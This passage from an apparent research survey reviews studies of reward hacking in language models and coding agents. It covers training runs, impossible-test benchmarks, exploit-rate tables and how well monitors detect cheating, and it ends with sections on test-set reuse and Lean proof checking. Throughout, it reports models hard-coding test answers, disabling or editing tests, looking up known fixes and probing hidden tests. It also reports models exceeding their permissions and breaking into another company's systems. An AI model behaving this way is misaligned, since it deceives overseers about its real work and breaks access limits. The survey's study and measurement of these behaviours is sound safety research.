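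Training had no single exploit to reinforce in these runs. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and the 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different. When a right program and a wrong one both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong one. These were small models writing short functions, so the result may not hold for agents that can search files and the web.

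*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce deliberate exploits. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and a secure checker for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit. The group then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the training settings, the mix of exploits and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt.

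The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the difference between the exploitable and secure scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that difference overstates deliberate exploitation, because many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker's limited tests missed.

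EleutherAI could not get high exploit rates from any run it could afford, so the effect of longer runs is unknown. The choice of model also mattered. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to exploit varied coding environments. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a smaller GPT-OSS model learned exploits even though it had first been trained on a set of values.

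### Finding the exploit first

Training can reward only what the model tries, so it can make an exploit more common only after the model has found it. This helps explain why some runs have large gaps and others have small ones.

The log-odds calculation leaves this out because it uses average rewards, as if the model tried every behaviour at every training step. Real training draws a limited number of attempts. If each step draws 512, an exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 will turn up about every other step, while one with a probability of one in a million has a 23% chance of turning up in 500 steps.

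In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested where exploits come from. In each puzzle, a model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target number. It can also pass by changing the puzzle or the test, so a hidden check on the original puzzle shows whether the answer is correct. Of eight models trained on these puzzles with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they had the same loophole.

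The team then gave the models that hadn't learned to cheat some worked examples before reinforcement learning. A stronger model, o4-mini, wrote the examples, and the team kept about 15,600 that passed the test. Around 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

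A few cheating examples did not have this effect on every model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated after seeing them, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. The team also repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training with the same loophole and reward but without the cheating examples. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any method they tried.

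In another test, the team kept the total at 2,000 examples and varied the share that showed cheating. The three small models began cheating later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three versions. It had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set, even though that set contained nearly 190 cheating examples and the 5% version only 100. The proportion of cheating examples may therefore matter more than the number, though the two sets also differed in size.

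The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, disabled the test nearly every time it cheated. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number instead.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes coding agents that were blocked from looking up fixes throughout training. When the developers lifted the block afterwards, the model's score fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use lookups well, so its attempts worked less often than ordinary debugging. A loophole that opens only after training may be of little use to a model that never practised exploiting it.

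Being inclined to cheat may also matter more than knowing how. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. If a model rarely tries an exploit, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it, even if the model could find one on request.

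### From discovery to dominance

How soon an exploit becomes common also depends on the details of training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding tasks with two known loopholes. Across 325 training runs, they recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts used an exploit.

A model that cheated more at the start did not always reach this point sooner. Drawing more attempts per task brought it forward, as one would expect if discovery depends partly on luck. Putting easy tasks before hard ones also brought it forward. A better order for the same tasks let Deng and colleagues train for almost twice as long before exploits took over. Chance also made a large difference. The median of five runs differed from the median of five more runs with the same settings by about 24% on average.

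Some flaws are easier to find because ordinary good work leads to them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a model that graded answers, so the reward was learned rather than programmed. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the bias. It tended to start sooner when the feature the grader favoured was already correlated with answer quality.

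An exploit that the model has found may still disappear during training. If a task has one correct answer and one gap answer, and both always pass, the formula that Moya and colleagues derive implies that a plain policy gradient increases the more common answer's share relative to the other. A rare exploit therefore declines relative to the correct answer on a task the model usually solves, but it can become dominant on a task where the correct answer is even rarer. In a real network, learning also carries over between tasks, so an exploit that becomes dominant on hard tasks may spread to easy ones.

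Models can start repeating an exploit even without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), already trained models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover a way to see the hidden answer, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

It would help developers to know which exploits a model is about to find. EleutherAI later tried to estimate how likely a model was to use particular exploits while they were still rare. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

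## Whether more capable models exploit tests more often

A more capable model is a stronger searcher even without further training against the test. Researchers can therefore also check the claim by giving the same tests to finished models of different ability and counting how often each one exploits them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results. Rogero (2026) reviewed their studies in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of dangers from advanced AI. Two studies found that more capable models generally exploit tests more, though each found one company's models to be an exception. A third found that more capable models exploit tests less.

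### Need, ability and inclination

A model needs an exploit if it can't pass the test by honest work. It can exploit the test if it can find a way to pass without doing the task. Its inclination is how often it uses an exploit it could find. A more capable model tends to need exploits less and to be better able to find them.

Let h be the share of tasks a model can solve honestly, f the share on which it could find an exploit, and w the chance that it uses an exploit when it needs one. If h and f are independent, and the model never exploits a test it could pass honestly, then

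exploit rate = (1 − h) × f × w

Suppose a weaker model can solve 40% of ordinary tasks and find an exploit on 20% of them, while a stronger model can solve 80% and find an exploit on 60%. When either model can't solve a task but can find an exploit, it uses the exploit half the time.

| Comparison | Weaker model's exploit rate | Stronger model's exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same ordinary tasks | 6% | 6% |
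| Tasks that nobody can pass honestly | 10% | 30% |
| Stronger model gets harder tasks, of which it solves 40% | 6% | 18% |
| Same ordinary tasks, but training has cut the stronger model's inclination to 5% | 6% | 0.6% |

The same two models can thus show no trend, a rise or a fall. The gap share can also move differently from the exploit rate. On the ordinary tasks, the two models have equal exploit rates, but exploits make up 13% of the weaker model's passes and 7% of the stronger model's.

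### Tests that honest work cannot pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest success impossible, so every model could pass only by exploiting the tests. They took tasks from two programming benchmarks and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description. Some versions had one wrong expected answer, and others had two tests that required different answers for the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told to follow the description and to stop if a test was flawed, so any pass counted as an exploit.

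On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5, which also performed best on the original tasks, passed 76% of the versions whose tests expected a wrong answer. On the versions with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-4.1, a less capable model, passed so rarely that two rounds with different agent software produced only 13 cases to classify. Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally cheat more. Among Claude models, however, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

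This result supports the claim only for tasks that no model can pass honestly. On ordinary tasks, the main reason to expect fewer exploits from a more capable model is that it is better able to do the work, but that ability doesn't help it pass these tests.

The rates also depend heavily on instructions. On contradictory versions of 103 shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Changing the prompt doesn't make a model worse at finding exploits, so the drop mostly reflects a change in inclination. The loosest prompt told the model to pass all the tests, so some of those passes may have been attempts to satisfy a confused request.

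Letting agents end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help also reduced cheating in some models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. Prompts don't always reduce cheating either. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in which the original prompt led to reward hacking 80% of the time. With four other prompts that asked in various ways for an honest solution, the rates were between 70% and 95%.

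Anthropic has also used impossible tasks to compare its models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time and Opus 4.6 24%. The newer model was probably less inclined to cheat, since it couldn't have lowered its rate by solving more of these tasks honestly.

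Ordinary benchmarks can also contain a few impossible tasks by accident. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. For nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers to known test cases on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but the difference is large, and the model and agent software were the same in both groups.

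### Tasks that a good programmer could solve

The results differ when honest work can pass the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees a description and tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then use several features together, as the description requires. *SpecBench* measures exploitation as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This difference shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, though it is not the same as a gap share.

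Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did much better on the hidden tests, so the difference between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. This matches the earlier resampling experiment, in which weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong.

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits. Most of the difference came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns created by the code for joining tables. A better programmer makes fewer mistakes of this kind, so the trend in *SpecBench* largely reflects competence and provides little evidence on whether more capable models are less inclined to cheat.

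Using a more capable model also didn't remove the problem. Claude Code, an agent running on Opus 4.6, still had differences of 43 to 48 percentage points. The differences were larger on larger tasks. Among the worst tenth of runs, the difference grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The same study also varied search strength by giving agents more rounds to improve a program. Longer searches did not reliably shrink the difference, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. In one run, the agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a program that only stored the answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the second program because its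 visible score was higher. So within this one benchmark, using a more capable model reduced the problem, but giving the same model more search often did not.

Improving the visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent could do the work but had no signal that it should.

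Gabor and colleagues ran every model with the same agent software on their mostly solvable problems. A May 2026 revision added Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Exploitation showed no clear trend over time across all models, but it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. Gabor and colleagues caution that newer models solve more of a fixed set of problems, so exploitation may have shifted to harder tasks outside the benchmark.

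### Harder versions of the same task

Thaman (2026) tested this possibility directly in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The benchmark has four families of six-step tasks, such as analysing server logs and speeding up a program. Every task can be solved honestly, but the agent may also find shortcuts, such as a file containing the answers or a check it can skip. The system logs every command and file access, and fixed rules then flag exploits. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found clear exploits in 47 of the 50 flagged runs and none of the 50 unflagged runs.

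Each step also has a hard version that has the same shortcuts but takes more work to solve honestly. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on standard versions and 23 on hard ones. The table shows nine of the 13 models, ordered by how often they completed the tasks correctly.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
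| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The exploit rate rose on the hard versions for all 13 models. For the two Claude models that started at zero, the rise is too small to be convincing on its own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones. The hard versions also had tighter time limits and more distractions, so the extra work may not be the only cause.

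Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on impossible tasks, where models cheated more if the original task was easy. The two results are compatible because a harder task makes an exploit more attractive only when honest work can pass. On an impossible task, the agent can pass only by cheating, however hard the original task was. A harder task can still make the exploit harder to build, since the agent may have to understand more of the code first.

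Ability poorly predicted exploitation. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the second and third columns is only 0.26. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 4.5 never exploited the standard versions, while o3 did so in nearly 12% of cases.

Training appears to matter more than capability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning. R1-Zero completed slightly more tasks and exploited them more than 20 times as often. The later stages differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't treat this as a clean test of reinforcement learning. The result is consistent with the earlier training runs, in which rewarded exploits became more common. OpenAI's reasoning models, which also had extensive reinforcement learning, had exploit rates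 between 6.8% and 11.8%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o.

### Exploits that the model did not need

The formula above assumes that a model exploits a test only when it can't pass honestly. An audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool, suggests that this is often false (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, June 2026). Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web, instead of working it out.

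Cursor then removed the projects' history and restricted internet access. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, so a loss of only 14 points suggests that the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks honestly. For most of them, then, it looked up the answer without needing to. (This assumes that it could still solve the tasks it had solved without retrieval. The restrictions may also have made some honest work harder.)

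The restrictions affected older models' scores much less, changing Opus 4.6's by less than one point. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the unrestricted score rose by 14.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, but only 6.0 points of that gain remained under the restrictions. Finding a published fix takes little skill, so the newer model's behaviour is probably due more to a stronger tendency to look for one than to a new ability.

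Jain concludes that exploitation is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, though GPT models didn't show the same increase. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, doesn't fit a simple trend with ability. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 but dropped more under the restrictions, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but this result reflects poorly on its own model.

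One comparison in the audit changes search strength without changing the model. The table shows how many points each model lost on SWE-bench Multilingual under the restrictions at different levels of reasoning.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |

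The losses are generally larger at the higher settings, which supports the claim for reasoning effort. They don't rise steadily, though, and differences of a point or two may be chance. Cursor also found that telling a model to work without stopping led it to attempt more exploits.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), by researchers at three Chinese institutions, also reports similar losses on the same benchmark. It closed four kinds of leak, and one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points.

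Unneeded exploits also appeared in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks. Across seven leading agents, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so many of these cases were not misunderstandings.

### Exploits that weaker models cannot find

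Ability matters more for exploits that take several steps. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, argues that models from before 2024 could not have carried out many recent exploits even if they had tried. If so, exploitation should jump when models become able to complete an exploit, but the argument doesn't show what further ability would do.

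A model can be inclined to exploit a test and still usually fail. Rogero's review gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking during a test of web research and tried to recover the answer key. Anthropic documented 18 such attempts, two of which succeeded. A more capable model with the same inclination could succeed more often.

METR's results are harder to turn into a trend because its tasks have changed over time. In 2025 it found that o3 attempted reward hacking in between 1% and 2% of its attempts, and that GPT-5 actually reward hacked in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%). In early 2026, according to Rogero, it found that Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of one set of programming tasks about 80% of the time. The same model gained almost nothing from leaked fixes in Cursor's comparison. Exploit rates therefore depend on the tasks as well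 as the model, so we can learn little about how models differ by comparing rates from different sets of tasks.

The clearest recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. METR (2026) detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but it didn't publish the percentage. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

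METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes human experts if the model completes it half the time. The result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

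METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Cheating therefore made it difficult to measure the model's ability, which a study of cheating and capability would need to do. METR judged from other benchmarks that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research tasks, so greater ability alone is unlikely to explain its record rate of cheating. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

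### Models trained after the exploits became known

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the public product, while the newer and more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

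A loss of ability can't explain such a drop, since GPT-6 Astra is better at finding security flaws. The drop suggests that developers can sharply reduce a model's inclination to use a kind of exploit they know about, but this may not carry over to exploits they don't know about. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

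The newest independent figures vary widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, exploiting the scoring or crossing a forbidden boundary in 0.8% of scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

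If capability were the main cause of exploitation, GPT-6.2 Astra should have one of the highest rates. But the tracker measures particular scenarios, and some users see the model differently. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wants something else. His judgment rests on impressions rather than a count, but it concerns a subtler behaviour than tampering with a score.

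Evaluators also keep moving to harder tasks, which can hide or reverse a trend. OpenAI encouraged researchers to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. Leading models' scores on SWE-bench Pro have risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% of its 731 public tasks in eight months. Once models solve most of a benchmark, many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests. When OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 didn't consistently solve, 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. A model that has solved nearly everything else can raise its score further mostly by passing problems like these, which may require an exploit.

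### What detection misses

A falling measured exploit rate can also mean that detection has got worse. Suppose a weaker model exploits 10% of tasks and a monitor catches 87% of these cases, giving a measured rate of 8.7%. If a stronger model exploits 15% but the monitor catches only half, the measured rate falls to 7.5%.

These detection rates are realistic. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tests, so every run contained some. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. In some of the missed cases, the agent had justified its change as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

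Hidden tests miss some programs that don't solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues found three by Claude Sonnet 4 that used a rule of thumb and passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The exploit rate depends heavily on whether such programs count. A GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5% of Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking under a strict definition, and 25.3% when rules of thumb counted too.

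Reading a model's reasoning helps catch many exploits, but not all. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was an efficient way to work. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because a developer that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

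### Isolating the strength of the search

None of these comparisons isolates ability, because a new model's inclination to cheat usually changes too. A cleaner experiment would train several sizes of one model on the same data with the same rewards, or run one model with different amounts of reasoning, as Cursor did. All versions would get the same tasks, instructions and tools.

Each version would then attempt the tasks under three conditions. In the first, every known exploit would be closed, so its pass rate would measure how much it can do honestly, and therefore how often it needs an exploit. In the second, it would be told to find an exploit, so its success rate would measure its ability to find them. In the third, the exploits would be open and the instructions ordinary, so the share of its available exploits that it used would measure its inclination to use them. Ability and inclination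 need separate measurements because, in EleutherAI's earlier experiment, two models found about the same number of exploits when asked to, but one used them far more often when nobody had asked.

The tasks should cover a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can compare models both on identical tasks and on tasks that each model solves equally often. Larger models may need fewer exploits on identical tasks, and matching solve rates mostly removes that advantage. If exploitation rose with model size only when solve rates were matched, larger models would be better at exploiting tests but would need to do so less often.

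Detection must work equally well for every model version. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plants exploits whose use a program can detect with certainty, so no judge has to interpret the model's behaviour. The exploits would have to be new to all the models, or the results would partly measure which exploits their developers had already trained against. Planted exploits can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a trap may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the experiment should also include some natural flaws and check manually whether models exploit them.

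It would also need about 2,300 independent attempts per model to distinguish an exploit rate of 1% from one of 2% by the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). METR's count for GPT-5 covered 789.

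## Strong searches that mostly stayed out of the gaps

Stronger search does not always lead into a checker's gaps, and two kinds of heavily searched checker have held up well. Researchers reused standard machine learning test sets for years with little harm, and programs that check mathematical proofs have rarely accepted an invalid one, even from the AI models of 2026.

A test set is a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, that a model isn't trained on. Researchers change a model, measure its accuracy on the test set, and keep the change if the accuracy rises. The gap contains models that do well on these examples but worse on new ones of the same kind, a failure known as overfitting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that reusing a test set is risky because the usual statistical guarantee assumes that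 a model is independent of the test examples, and a model designed using earlier scores isn't.

### New tests for old models

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They built new test sets from the same sources using the same procedures, then ran dozens of published models on the old and new tests.

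Accuracy on the new tests fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The most accurate models tended to lose less, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause. They generally came later and had more years of selection behind them, so overfitting should have made them lose the most. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, compared with 1.1 for ImageNet.

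A slightly harder test would produce the same pattern. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each classifier has a skill level, each image has a difficulty level, and accuracy depends on the difference between the two through a bell curve. The last column of the table shows the model's predictions if the new CIFAR-10 images are 0.45 standard deviations harder for every classifier.

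| Classifier | Old test | New test | Predicted from difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The predictions are all within half a point, so extra overfitting in the better models can explain little. Difficulty also mattered on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled images, and average accuracy changed by between −11.8 and +2.1 points, depending on how readily paid workers had recognised the objects.

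They couldn't rule out that reuse had hurt every model about equally. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

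The largest of the competitions scored on accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely, even among the top tenth. In another, the top tenth's public scores were about one point higher than their private scores. Closer statistical tests found more signs of overfitting among top submissions than among each team's first submission, so selection probably caused some overfitting. The effects were typically below one point.

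Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger average differences. One hadn't split its data properly, and the others had very little test data. One public test contained only 90 examples, and another competition took all its data from seven people.

### Why thousands of tries add so little

Suppose researchers fix k models in advance and choose the one with the highest accuracy on n test items. Each model's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by a random error with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve. The largest of k such errors averages at most √(2 log k) standard deviations, so

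average overestimate ≤ √(log k / (2n))

Researchers usually compare models on 50,000 ImageNet images. With that many items, trying 10,000 models allows an overestimate of 0.96 percentage points, and trying a million allows only 1.2. With 90 items, however, even 1,000 models allow an overestimate of 20 points, so it isn't surprising that the smallest Kaggle tests did badly.

The errors are also small compared with the real differences between models. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, the earlier formula for normal errors implies that about 99.8% of any gain in score on 50,000 items is real.

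The bound no longer holds when later models depend on earlier scores, as they normally do in research. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that an experimenter can see how the first models did before designing the next one.

Suppose the labels are yes or no, and 10,000 classifiers answer all 50,000 items by guessing at random. The best will score about 50.9%. Someone who knows all the scores can reverse the answers of every classifier that got less than half right, then take a majority vote. The vote will be right on about 64% of the test items but no better than chance on new items. With about 50,000 submissions, someone could instead reach 100% on the test by changing one answer at a time and keeping each change that raises the score.

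Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why nothing like this happened. Researchers may pay attention only to clear improvements, which limits how much they learn from the test. They also consider only a narrow range of models, all of which must first do well on separate training data. The CIFAR-10 networks made many of the same errors, which suggests they were fairly similar, but the experiments don't show which explanation matters more.

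Automatic tuning against a fixed set of examples has a more mixed record. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best training settings and found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The ImageNet and Kaggle results are old now, and benchmarks do become less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, neither of which is overfitting through repeated selection.

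One was false rejects. In the audit described earlier, 35.5% of the problems had tests that required particular details of the code, such as a function name missing from the task description. Another 18.8% had tests for features the description didn't specify.

The other was leaked answers. The tasks come from public projects, and AI developers also train models on code from those projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a detail that the task description left out, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included that detail, which appears in the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text.

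A leaked answer is poor evidence that harder search finds more gaps, because the model knows the answer before its first attempt and can raise its score without searching against the test. The wrong patches counted earlier are better evidence, and they need a different remedy. Stronger tests catch wrong patches but not memorised fixes, which usually work. New, unpublished tasks remove the memorised fixes, but wrong patches will still pass if the new tests are as weak as the old ones.

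SWE-bench Verified is also small, with 500 tasks. If 100 models each truly solved 80% of tasks like these and their errors were independent, the highest score among them would average about 84.5%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

### A checker with almost no gap

Proof assistants check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a component called the kernel does this checking. An AI system can produce the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel checks every step.

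If the kernel works correctly, it accepts no false proofs of the stated theorem, so b is zero in the formula b / (a + b). The gap share then stays at zero no matter how many attempts the search makes or how capable the model is, and any extra proofs a stronger search gets accepted are real.

Results from late 2026 fit this well. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and for how long. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day.

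Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three had Lean code. About 55% of the 722 papers had none, so three chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six.

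### Proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so the statement is false because a, b and c can all be zero. This mistake does little damage, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be much easier to prove than the real theorem.

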